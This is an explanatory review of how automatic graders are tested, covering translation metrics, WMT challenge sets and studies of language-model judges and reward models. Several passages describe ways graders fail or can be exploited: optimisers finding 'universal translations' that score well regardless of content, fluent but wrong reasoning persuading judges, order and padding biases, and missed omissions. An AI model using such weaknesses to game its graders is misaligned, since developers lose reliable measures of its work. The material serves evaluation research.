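In 2025 MetricX-25 still placed empty translations in the middle of its range, possibly because its scale had changed. Juraska and colleagues removed the earlier versions' penalty cap of 25 because a long document can contain many errors, but they left the synthetic examples labelled 25. A complete document translation with six major errors has a penalty of 30, so an empty translation labelled 25 would count as better. Juraska and colleagues considered the mismatch minor because most of the synthetic examples are sentences.

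A rule could fix all of this, because a program can recognise an empty string without a neural network. BLEU and several other metrics already give such strings their lowest score, and the *Hy-MT3* developers count every empty translation as zero. But not everyone does this, and the omission can affect human evaluation as well as leaderboards. In 2024 WMT's organisers used MetricX-23 and a version of COMETKiwi to decide which translation systems human raters would see. Knowles and colleagues objected because of their results on empty strings. If a metric misses certain errors, using it to select systems will also affect the human ratings that later metrics train on.

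Wrong-language output is harder to catch with a rule, especially when two languages look alike. In 2025 the researchers took 18 Japanese texts that should have been translated into Chinese and gave graders two bad candidate translations for each, one entirely in English and one mixing English and Chinese. COMETKiwi and UvA-MT each ranked the English text higher in 17 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. Mr7.2.1, a prompted language model, ranked the mixed text higher in all 18.

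Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that how to score a mixture is debatable, but a reader who knows only Chinese can understand some of the mixture and none of the English. MetricX-25 also had the information it needed, because its developers had added the names of both languages to the input, partly so that it could identify when untranslated text was appropriate. The English candidate had the right meaning, which apparently affected these three metrics' scores more than its language did, as with MonoTransQuest in 2021.

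### Failures that researchers found without designing them

Another way to avoid the recipe problem is to let an optimiser look for bad text. In *BLEURT has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to raise their expected score on a metric, then examined the output. With two metrics, BLEURT and BARTScore, they found "universal translations", sentences that score well almost regardless of what the translation should say. They blamed skewed training data and the design of the metrics, and made the metrics more robust by adding word-level constraints.

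A universal translation is an unrelated sentence, but the unrelated sentences in ordinary challenge sets don't test for this failure well. They are drawn more or less at random, so they measure a metric's average performance rather than the worst case, which is what an optimiser searches for. A metric could catch 99% of random unrelated sentences and still have a universal translation, and a system trained on the metric's scores would need to find only one.

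The first MSLC, in 2023, similarly found that some metrics gave the same score to many different translations. The researchers called these scores "universal scores" and did not see them again in 2024 or 2025.

The most direct way to answer the objection is to have people label errors in ordinary system output. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) did this for *HalOmi*, which covers 18 translation directions. Annotators marked omissions and hallucinations at both the sentence and word level. Because such failures are rare, the researchers used automatic detectors to choose many of the sentences, so the collection may underrepresent failures that all the detectors miss.

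Their main finding is that conclusions drawn from a single language pair mostly did not hold when they repeated earlier comparisons of detection methods across many languages. The same caution applies to the Japanese–Chinese results above and to the English–German results that developers have often used to show that synthetic training works.

### The challenge sets of WMT 2025

Four teams submitted challenge sets to WMT in 2025, and Lavie and colleagues summarise the results. MSLC was the smallest, with 369 items.

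CoDrift, a constructed set by Tan and colleagues, comes closer to a realistic failure. Each candidate starts as a faithful translation and then drifts into fluent text that is not in the source. The researchers used a language model to write the continuations and varied their length and how close they stayed to the topic. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these candidates high scores.

This tests how far MetricX's synthetic training generalises. The synthetic data for MetricX-24 includes wholly unrelated text and translations that stop early, but no good translations with unrelated text appended. To score these correctly, the grader must detect the extra text even though most of the source has been translated. Training on wholly unrelated text was apparently not enough for it to do this reliably.

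GAMBIT+, by Filandrianos and colleagues, tests whether graders score masculine and feminine translations of the same text differently. The source texts, in English, Turkish or Finnish, mention an occupation without giving the person's gender, but the target languages require one. Each source has two translations that differ only in gender, so a fair grader should score them about equally. All the graders in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference. With hundreds of thousands of items, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size matters more. The average gap, after normalisation, was under 4% for a group of metrics called Polycand and over 100% for UvA-MT. Most graders favoured the masculine version overall, but often preferred the feminine one for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

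The remaining set, SSA-MTE, contains no constructed errors. Li and colleagues collected nearly 12,800 human ratings of adequacy for the output of six translation systems, in 11 language pairs that include African languages. Most graders' rank correlation with the ratings was below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it was about 0.1. chrF, which counts shared letter sequences, did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry. This is unsurprising, because MetricX was trained on ratings from WMT, which has mostly covered other languages. Training on synthetic failures can't fully make up for that, because the model still has to be able to process the language in which the failure occurs.

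Graders also have trouble locating real errors. Another part of the 2025 task asked systems to mark the erroneous words in ordinary translations. GemSpanEval, Google's entry, had the best average F1 at 13.5%, while a second human annotator reached 47.5% on the language pairs with two sets of annotations. People disagree about where an error begins and ends, but the human score is still more than three times as high. The best metric had reached 26.9 on constructed errors, but under different rules, so the two metric scores aren't strictly comparable. A real translation can contain several overlapping errors, which makes locating them harder than finding one planted mistake.

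### Agreement with raters in 2026

In the 2026 findings of WMT's evaluation task, the organisers conclude that, on ordinary output, "compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues similarly report in *CompactQE* that language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with people more closely at the system level than traditional neural metrics did.

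The table shows some of the scores that *Hy-MT3* reproduces from the findings. They are averages over the eight language pairs that the organisers prioritised.

| Grader | Uses a reference? | Segment level | System level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (judge) | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (judge) | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
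| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly (judge, Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The best graders based on language models are well ahead of conventional metrics, even without references. The Tencent developers conclude that all such graders clearly beat conventional metrics, but in their own table gemba-poly is below both chrF and COMET-22.

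The lower half of the table is more relevant to constructed tests, because it nearly reverses their results. In ACES, the 2022 challenge set, word counting came last, and COMETKiwi did well on untranslated text and on the sentences about bakers. In 2026, COMETKiwi has the lowest score in the table, and chrF scores higher than every learned metric. SpBLEU, a variant of BLEU, reached 0.725.

The references may be part of the explanation. WMT (2026) announced that its references would come from corrected machine translations or from automatic generation and selection. A corrected machine translation shares much of its wording with the original output and probably with similar translations, which could make overlap a better guide to quality than usual. This can't be the whole explanation, because professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch and YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore still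 took the top three places at the segment level. Another possible cause is the tuning of translation systems towards learned metrics, which seems to have distorted some scores in 2025.

Tests on constructed errors and tests on real translations measure different things. COMETKiwi can distinguish a translation with a male baker from one with a female baker, yet predict poorly which of two ordinary translations people will prefer. Overlap metrics can rank ordinary translations fairly well even though they easily fail on minimal pairs, because errors like those in ACES account for only a small part of the difference in quality between real systems.

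### Checking constructed tests against human ratings

If constructed errors were a good substitute for human ratings, they would rank metrics in the same order as the ratings do. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) tested this directly for translation, summarisation and question answering.

They asked a language model to rewrite references at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe hallucination (level 5). For each metric $i$ they calculated $r_{\text{syn}}^i$, the rank correlation between its scores and the damage levels, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. They also calculated $r_{\text{hum}}^i$, the metric's rank correlation with human ratings of real outputs. The "meta-correlation" compares the two lists:

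$$MC=\rho\bigl(r_{\text{hum}},\,r_{\text{syn}}\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the damaged texts and the human ratings rank the metrics identically, and about 0 if the rankings have nothing to do with each other.

The meta-correlation depends only on the order in which the two tests rank the metrics. Suppose three metrics have correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 with human judgments, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with the damage levels. The meta-correlation is 1, even though the constructed test makes every metric look much better than it is.

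The table gives the lowest and highest values across three language models, each prompted with and without examples.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Question answering, English (MOCHA) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Translation, Czech–Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation, English–Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation, English–Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

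For questions in Czech, the constructed test is a good substitute for real errors, and five wordings of the prompt gave similar results. For English questions, the outcome depends heavily on which model introduces the errors. Results for summarisation varied even more, with 0.04 in one setting and 0.83 in another.

Among the translation results, only Czech–Ukrainian looks good, and Eigler and colleagues explain that this is partly an artefact. The standard version of ROUGE, an overlap metric, discards Cyrillic letters, so it fails completely on Ukrainian. Any test will rank a broken metric last, which makes the rankings agree more closely. The results for English–Hausa and Xhosa–Zulu were closer to those in the last two rows.

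Eigler and colleagues attribute the weak English–Czech result to the translation systems, which are all so good that ranking them is difficult. If so, part of the problem is that the human ratings contain little signal for a metric to match. That is plausible, but they also expected lower-resource pairs to be easier because their output varies more, and Icelandic did no better than Czech. Another explanation is that detecting severe damage and weighing small flaws are separate abilities.

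The high meta-correlations also warrant caution because the researchers used only seven metrics and obtained more data points by running each with several settings. BLEU, for instance, did worse in both tests when it used longer word sequences. A high meta-correlation may therefore show mainly that damaged text can separate poor settings of BLEU from everything else, which is easier than choosing between two good learned metrics.

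### When there are no ratings to check against

Developers cannot always check their graders against human ratings. Teams in WMT's 2026 task had to submit their graders' scores before any human ratings of the new translations existed, so Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, could check only whether their judge's results looked reasonable. FACET checks for accuracy errors with the source text and for fluency errors without it, which is a sensible precaution against confusing the two.

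The judge ranked translation systems mostly as expected, except that human translations made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. Kim and colleagues say they cannot tell without human judgements whether the corrected translations really were better or the judge ranks text higher when it stays close to the structure of the source.

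Much of the 2026 data consists of speech transcripts, and in trial runs the judge marked "um" and "uh" as translation errors, a problem that the standard methods for damaging text do not cover. The team added an instruction to ignore these filler words. Real data helps expose such problems because nobody has to think of them in advance.

The situation was worse for Northern Sámi, because Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had no rated translations and neither of them speaks the language. They took 2,000 of the longer English–Northern Sámi segments in WMT's data and treated a random half as free of errors. They damaged the other half with punctuation errors, deleted words, random Northern Sámi words and pieces of the English source. Then they used the set to help choose a prompt and a model for their judge.

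Garland and Berger acknowledge that this is far from a real development set. They assumed that the undamaged half had no errors, since neither of them could read it. The damage also has the weakness that DEMETR exposed in 2022. Random words and leftover English spoil the sentence itself, so a grader could detect much of the damage without comparing the translation with its source. Swapping in other Northern Sámi sentences would have been just as easy, and a grader would have needed that comparison to detect them.

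The team compared commercial models with NorMistral, an open model that specialises in the languages of Norway. The commercial models did better on the damaged set, but the team had written the prompt for those models and could not tell whether the result was due to the models, the prompt or the arbitrary way they had made the errors. They submitted two versions of the judge, one using a newer model for Northern Sámi and two other small languages, and relied on WMT's human ratings to determine which was better.

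## 2023 to 2026: the same tests applied to language-model judges

Besides translations, developers use language-model judges to score essays, medical advice, mathematical solutions and transcripts of software agents' work. Researchers have introduced errors into all of these to test whether the judges detect them.

A language-model judge needs no training on human ratings, so a shortage of bad examples in those ratings can't explain its failures, as it could for a learned metric. A developer who wants to add damaged examples to the training data has to retrain the judge, which some researchers have since done. The wording of the prompt is also part of the grader, so a result for "GPT-4 as a judge" means little without the prompt.

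A judge can also explain its verdict in writing, which people can check. But the explanation may not match the score. Judges sometimes point out an error and still give full credit.

The biggest change is the task. A translation's source determines what it should contain, but a question like "How can I improve my time management skills?" has many good answers. Deleting a sentence therefore nearly always damages a translation but may improve an answer. To account for this, builders of challenge sets have people check the altered answers or choose tasks with a clear right answer.

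Most of the translation failures have counterparts in chatbot answers. Unrelated text becomes a fluent answer to a different question. Undertranslation becomes an answer that omits a fact, a step or part of what the user asked for, and duplication becomes padding with repeated sentences. Wrong numbers and names carry over unchanged. An untranslated copy of the source has no real counterpart, and neither does an exact copy of the reference, since open-ended tasks have no single reference. Judges also face false statements and faulty reasoning, which hardly arise as errors in translation. A translator should faithfully reproduce a false statement in the source, and a translation has no reasoning of its own.

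### Polished answers that ignore the instruction

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early challenge set for language-model judges. It has 419 pairs of answers, each with one that follows an instruction and one that does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to look better than the right one.

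The largest adversarial group, with 134 pairs, resembles the unrelated sentences in translation tests. For each instruction, Zeng and colleagues searched the same dataset for a similar one that called for a different answer. The correct candidate was a fairly weak model's answer to the original instruction. The wrong candidate was an answer to the similar instruction, written by a person or a stronger model, so it was usually well written but beside the point.

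GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose correctly in 64.2% of these pairs and averaged 73.1% across the four adversarial groups. It reached 93.5% on 100 other pairs taken from ordinary preference data and cleaned up. Two experts agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, so the right choice was usually clear.

Better prompts closed part of the gap. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as checking first whether the answer carries out the instruction, raised the adversarial average to 80.8%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own answer and a list of criteria before choosing, the average rose to 82.8%. But asking it to reason before choosing, with the same rules, lowered the average to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer in its reasoning.

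Weaker judges, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, did little better than random choice on the adversarial pairs, and sometimes worse. ChatGPT's low score is partly a result of the design, because the researchers had discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. Two reward models did worse still, at 31.1% and 38.0%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

### Damaged answers with unchanged scores

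*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested smaller and more varied errors. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then altered the answers in 22 ways, from misspellings to wrong formulas, and graduate students checked the results. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 contain only harmless changes, a control that DEMETR lacked.

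The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, now acting as the judge, missed the damage. The last column shows how often a harmless change affected the result.

| Method | Long-form writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 17% |
| Score with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| Score with explanation, one criterion and a detailed rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 3% |
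| Comparison of two answers, with one criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 28% |
| Score with a reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

When the judge scored answers without a reference, a miss usually meant that the damaged answer got the same score as the original. Such ties are likely on a coarse scale, and the rubric in the third row allowed only scores from 1 to 3. Extending the scale to 5 helped slightly. Some misses are also defensible. The second method missed 80% of misspellings, but one misspelt word in a long answer perhaps shouldn't lower the score by a whole point. Missing 59% of the wrong numbers in factual answers is harder to excuse.

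Asking the judge for an explanation seems to help, since it then caught 43% of the damage to long-form writing instead of 27%. But harmless changes also affected the score more often, in 29% of cases instead of 17%. So part of the improvement probably comes from the scores varying more.

The last row uses a different standard, so its much better results are not directly comparable with the others. The judge had the undamaged answer as a reference, and a miss meant giving the damaged answer full marks. A judge that never gives full marks would therefore pass every item. Llama 3 70B came close to this, missing at most 5% of the damage in any category but giving full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. The reference was also the text that the researchers had damaged to make the candidate, so the two matched far more closely than they normally would.

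Doddapaneni and colleagues also checked the written explanations when the score had not changed. Some mentioned the error, but counting these as successes improved the results only slightly.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

Comparing two answers directly should make small differences easier to see, and in the table above, the pairwise prompt caught more factual errors than any single-answer prompt without a reference. But it missed more of the other three kinds of damage than a prompt that simply asked for a score and an explanation. A judge comparing two answers may also favour one because it comes first or second.

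KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, measured this in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that runs on a laptop. KC took ten good answers per language and damaged each in five ways, at two levels of severity:

- cutting off the end
- shuffling the sentences
- changing numbers
- deleting names
- padding the answer with repeated sentences

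The judge compared every damaged answer with its original twice, once in each order. Order consistency is the share of pairs in which it picked the same answer both times.

| Language | Accuracy | Order consistency | Padded answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

The accuracy figures, which look respectable for a small model, count each order separately. If none of the verdicts were ties, the first two columns imply that the undamaged answer won in both orders in 63% of English pairs and only 40% of Swahili pairs, compared with 25% for a judge that guessed. In the other 37% of English pairs, the judge's choice depended entirely on the order.

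Some of those pairs may have contained little damage for the judge to find. Changing numbers has no effect on an answer without any, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters that a program could use to recognise names. The padding results come from only 40 verdicts per language, with 3 wrong choices in English and 10 in Hindi. In English at least, the judge chose padded answers less often than damaged answers overall. KC doesn't give separate results for the other four kinds of damage.

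KC combines accuracy, consistency and the two biases into one reliability score, which is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. It penalises a judge for favouring padded answers only if the judge prefers them more than half the time, which did not happen in any of the four languages.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score answers one at a time. Their data came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria. A criterion might require the answer to name a standard second-line drug and the correct starting dose. For each of 493 criteria, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge then decided whether each answer passed.

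| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good answer passed | 186 | 37.7% |
| Only the bad answer passed | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both passed | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both failed | 112 | 22.7% |

Tossing a coin for each answer would put about a quarter of the pairs in each row, so the judge did only a little better than chance. It passed 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Mistakes by Mistral-7B, which had to write medically correct answers on request, may partly explain this. But the researchers inspected the pairs, and they would have to have missed a great many bad ones to account for a result this weak.

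In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer and reversed the criterion, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of answers by one model (Gemma) and 32.2% of answers by another (Llama). Most of the remaining answers failed both the criterion and its opposite. The researchers also found that a simple classifier could predict the judge's verdicts well above chance from the text of the criterion alone. This result calls for the same caution as the similar sentinel experiments on translation metrics, because some criteria are harder to meet, and a classifier can therefore predict failure even if the judge reads every answer carefully. The reversed criteria are better evidence that this judge often did not read the answers carefully.

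The judge scored 60% on the medical answers, with each pair of equal verdicts counted as half right, compared with 81.5% for nearly the same model in KC's English comparisons. Pairwise comparison may explain some of this difference, since pass-or-fail verdicts cannot rank two passing answers. But the medical criteria also required more knowledge than noticing shuffled sentences does. A fair test would give one judge the same pairs in both formats. Doddapaneni and colleagues did this, with mixed results.

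### Broken steps in a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use judges to check it. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well judges do this. They took 450 math solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct, and replaced one step from the middle of each with a plausible rewrite that does not follow from the earlier steps, such as "subtract 19x" instead of "add 19x".

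The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Mittal and Arike gave the judges either a single step with everything before it or the whole solution. They also ran the judges on the intact versions.

| Judge | Broken step flagged | Intact step flagged | Damaged solution flagged | Intact solution flagged | Right step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
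| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most broken steps, but it also flagged almost 30% of the correct ones, so o4-mini was much better at telling the two apart. When judging whole solutions, all three judges found fault with 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. A typical solution has 13 steps, and a judge can raise a false alarm at any of them. A developer who used such a judge to filter training data would discard a large share of the good solutions.

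These judges were good at catching wrong numbers. When only numbers were changed, o4-mini caught 93% of the broken steps, whereas COMET and similar learned metrics hardly lower their scores for a wrong number. In mathematics the judge can check a number against the previous steps. The judge had more trouble with steps that contained few symbols. It caught only 81% of the moderate rewrites, which change more of the wording but still sound plausible, although there were only 37 of them.

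### Fluent reasoning for a wrong answer

Reasoning can also persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten judges whether answers to short factual questions were correct. Each judge saw the answers alone in one condition and with the reasoning that had led to them in the other. The study left this reasoning unaltered, so the errors are ones that models make themselves.

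The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, calculated from their figures for 500 questions. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that was right 23% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger one that was right 46% of the time.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
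| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The small model's reasoning misled the small judge but helped two of the three stronger ones, which could apparently spot its mistakes. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected more right answers, 44% instead of 9%.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge in the table. Without the reasoning, the judges rejected at least three quarters of the wrong answers, so they had some ability to recognise them. With it, even the most resistant judge accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. Fluent but unrelated translations pose the same problem for graders, except that here the judges are misled by persuasive argument rather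 than fluent language. The problem may get worse as the models under evaluation improve.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning without changing its answers. When the statements came at the beginning, the share of answers accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Placing them at the end had less effect on GPT-4o, which still accepted 39.2%. Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, though the version with the most false statements raised GPT-4o's acceptance slightly, to 23.4%.

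Tu and colleagues describe this as disrupting fluency, but each inserted sentence is fluent by itself, and the insertions instead make the whole text less coherent. A judge could also reasonably take stray facts about the Earth as a sign that the model had malfunctioned. Still, such a large change in verdicts on identical answers shows that presentation strongly affected these judges.

The judges had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Reasoning first might have let them check the claims and made them harder to persuade, although it did not help GPT-4 on LLMBar.

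### Why missing text is hard to notice

Omissions were among the errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed most when Doddapaneni and colleagues tested it as a judge. Depending on the prompt, it failed to lower its score for 64% to 99% of answers that had lost an important fact. It missed 43% to 92% of answers that did less than the user had asked, but only 20% to 38% of those that did more.

The comparison puts the judge at a slight disadvantage. The people who checked the altered answers could also see the originals and knew which fact had been removed. The judge was given only the altered answer, which can read as complete even when an important fact is missing.

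In another experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The judges' average ratings were between 3.75 and 3.90 when 10% of the steps were missing, and still between 2.91 and 3.29 when 70% were missing. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the solutions with the deleted steps in view. Its average at 70% deletion was then 2.17, compared with 2.95 when it could not see them. They used these lower ratings as the standard for all three judges, which is a weakness because no person confirmed them. The ratings do show, however, that GPT-4.1 judged more strictly when it knew what was missing.

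In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. They gave 14 models both the original and the shortened text, so the models didn't have to guess, and asked them to list the missing lines. The table shows F1 scores for some of the models.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
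| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Added text was much easier to find than deleted text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Deletions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, which is a problem for judges because a real answer may lack just one important point.

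Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which these models connect different parts of a text. For each word, the model computes a query, compares it with the keys of all the words it can look back to, and draws most of its information from the words whose keys match best. The model can find an inserted line directly because that line has its own keys. A deleted line has none, so to notice the gap, the model has to check each line of the original against the shortened version and find the one without a match.

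To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, and performance rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the markers also show where the gaps are, which would help under almost any explanation. The best models also scored above 95 on number sequences, many of which follow a regular pattern, so attention does not make gaps impossible to find. Models that reasoned first often wrote text several times as long as the original document, perhaps because they were reconstructing it line by line.

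Fu and colleagues ask whether people can rely on judges that overlook missing information, but their experiment doesn't answer this directly. Their task is to list every missing line, while a judge has to notice that something important is absent. A file-comparison program would also solve their task perfectly. Judges are needed when two texts differ in wording as well as content, and omissions could be easier or harder to detect in that case.

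If the explanation is right, a list of required points should help by giving the judge specific things to check for. HealthBench's criteria work this way. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did little better than chance even with such criteria, so a list alone is not enough for a small judge.

### Small judges and more capable ones

The most capable judges in these tests, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led WMT's 2026 comparison on ordinary translations, were not tested. The failure rates therefore apply to the models named here, and newer judges may do considerably better.

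Among the judges that researchers tested, the more capable models usually performed better. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by a wide margin on LLMBar, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less swayed by DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning than Qwen3-8B was. But o4-mini outperformed the more expensive GPT-4.1 at checking mathematical steps.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that builds such tests automatically. The paper uses it to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that costs much less to run. Llama had the best average on two sets of questions about harmful requests. On FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety, it scored 78.8%, while the others scored between 63.5% and 70.0%.

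Seven of the eight tests behind the FORTRESS average make changes that preserve the meaning, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, so the correct verdict stays the same. The average therefore doesn't show that Llama is better at catching damage. Only one test, label flip, rewrites an answer so that its correct verdict is reversed. The four judges averaged 50% on it, their lowest result on any of the eight tests and no better than chance for a yes-or-no decision.

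The test had only ten answers, so even that average is uncertain. Some rewrites may also have failed to reverse the correct verdict. GPT-4o mini wrote them, and its safety training may have stopped it from turning a refusal into a truly harmful answer. When the researchers used GPT-4o to damage 16 agent transcripts, people had to correct 14 of them, mainly because of such safeguards.

A control in Dev and colleagues' study weakens their conclusion that changes in layout confuse judges more than changes in wording. On a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score in only 37.5% of cases when the essay was an unaltered duplicate, compared with 35% to 52.5% after layout changes. Most of the errors after layout changes therefore cannot come from the layout. On the two sets about harmful requests, the judges did somewhat worse after layout changes than on duplicates,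 which is consistent with a small effect.

The results are clearer for the transcripts of agents carrying out harmful tasks, because people had corrected those transcripts. The researchers edited 16 transcripts to violate the scoring criteria and another 16 to satisfy them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama each caught 14 of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, caught 11. Gemini wrongly flagged four of the satisfactory transcripts, and the other three judges flagged one each. Differences of three transcripts are too small to rank the judges, but a developer choosing between them would still want both counts, because missed violations and false alarms have very different consequences.

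## 2024 to 2026: training judges and reward models on constructed bad answers

MetricX-24 improved after its developers added unrelated, shortened and empty translations to its training data. From 2024 on, other researchers tried the same method on graders of chatbot answers. MetricX learns from penalties, so someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a missing clause. Reward models and trained judges usually learn from pairs of answers, so someone only has to decide which answer is better. This makes labelling easier, but it is harder to be sure that the chosen answer really is better, because most questions have many good answers.

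### One borrowed answer, step by step

The simplest way to construct a bad answer is to take a good answer to a different prompt. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt?" and the good answer is "Rinse the stain, rub in some washing-up liquid and wash the shirt as usual." The borrowed answer comes from a prompt about taking up running: "Start with three short sessions a week. Run for one minute, walk for two, and repeat this eight times. Add a minute of running each week."

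A reward model might score the good answer 1.0 and the borrowed one 2.0, because the borrowed one is longer and more detailed. The pairwise loss is then

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})=-\log\sigma(1.0-2.0)=1.31.$$

To lower the loss, training raises the first score and lowers the second, each in proportion to $1-\sigma(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})$, which is 0.73 here. With a step size of 1, the good answer moves to 1.73 and the borrowed one to 1.27, and the loss falls to 0.49. (Real training adjusts the network's weights, which moves the scores indirectly and usually by much less.)

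With this pair alone, the model could lower the loss just as well by ignoring the prompt and learning that advice about running is bad. The reverse pair prevents this because its prompt is about running and the stain answer loses. If the model ignores the prompt, each answer has one fixed score, so a gap of $d$ in the first pair is a gap of $-d$ in the second, and the two losses add up to at least $2\log 2=1.39$. A model that uses the prompt can reach a gap of 5 in both pairs, for a total loss of 0.013.

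When the two scores differ by 5, the gradient on each score has a magnitude of only 0.0067, a small fraction of what it was at the start, so the grader learns almost nothing more from the pair. A grader soon reaches that gap when the bad answer to a laundry question is advice about running, because it can tell the two answers apart by topic without learning to recognise bad advice about laundry.

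### Making the bad answers hard enough

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, started from 700,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For each prompt, they borrowed four answers, two from each of two other prompts chosen at random. They counted both of the prompt's own answers, even the rejected one, as better than any of the borrowed ones, which gave eight new pairs. They counted any two borrowed answers as a tie, which gave six more.

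Under this scheme, every answer is the preferred one in four new pairs for its own prompt and the rejected one in four new pairs for other prompts, so length, bold type and stock phrases cannot predict which answer in a new pair is preferred. In the original data, the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time.

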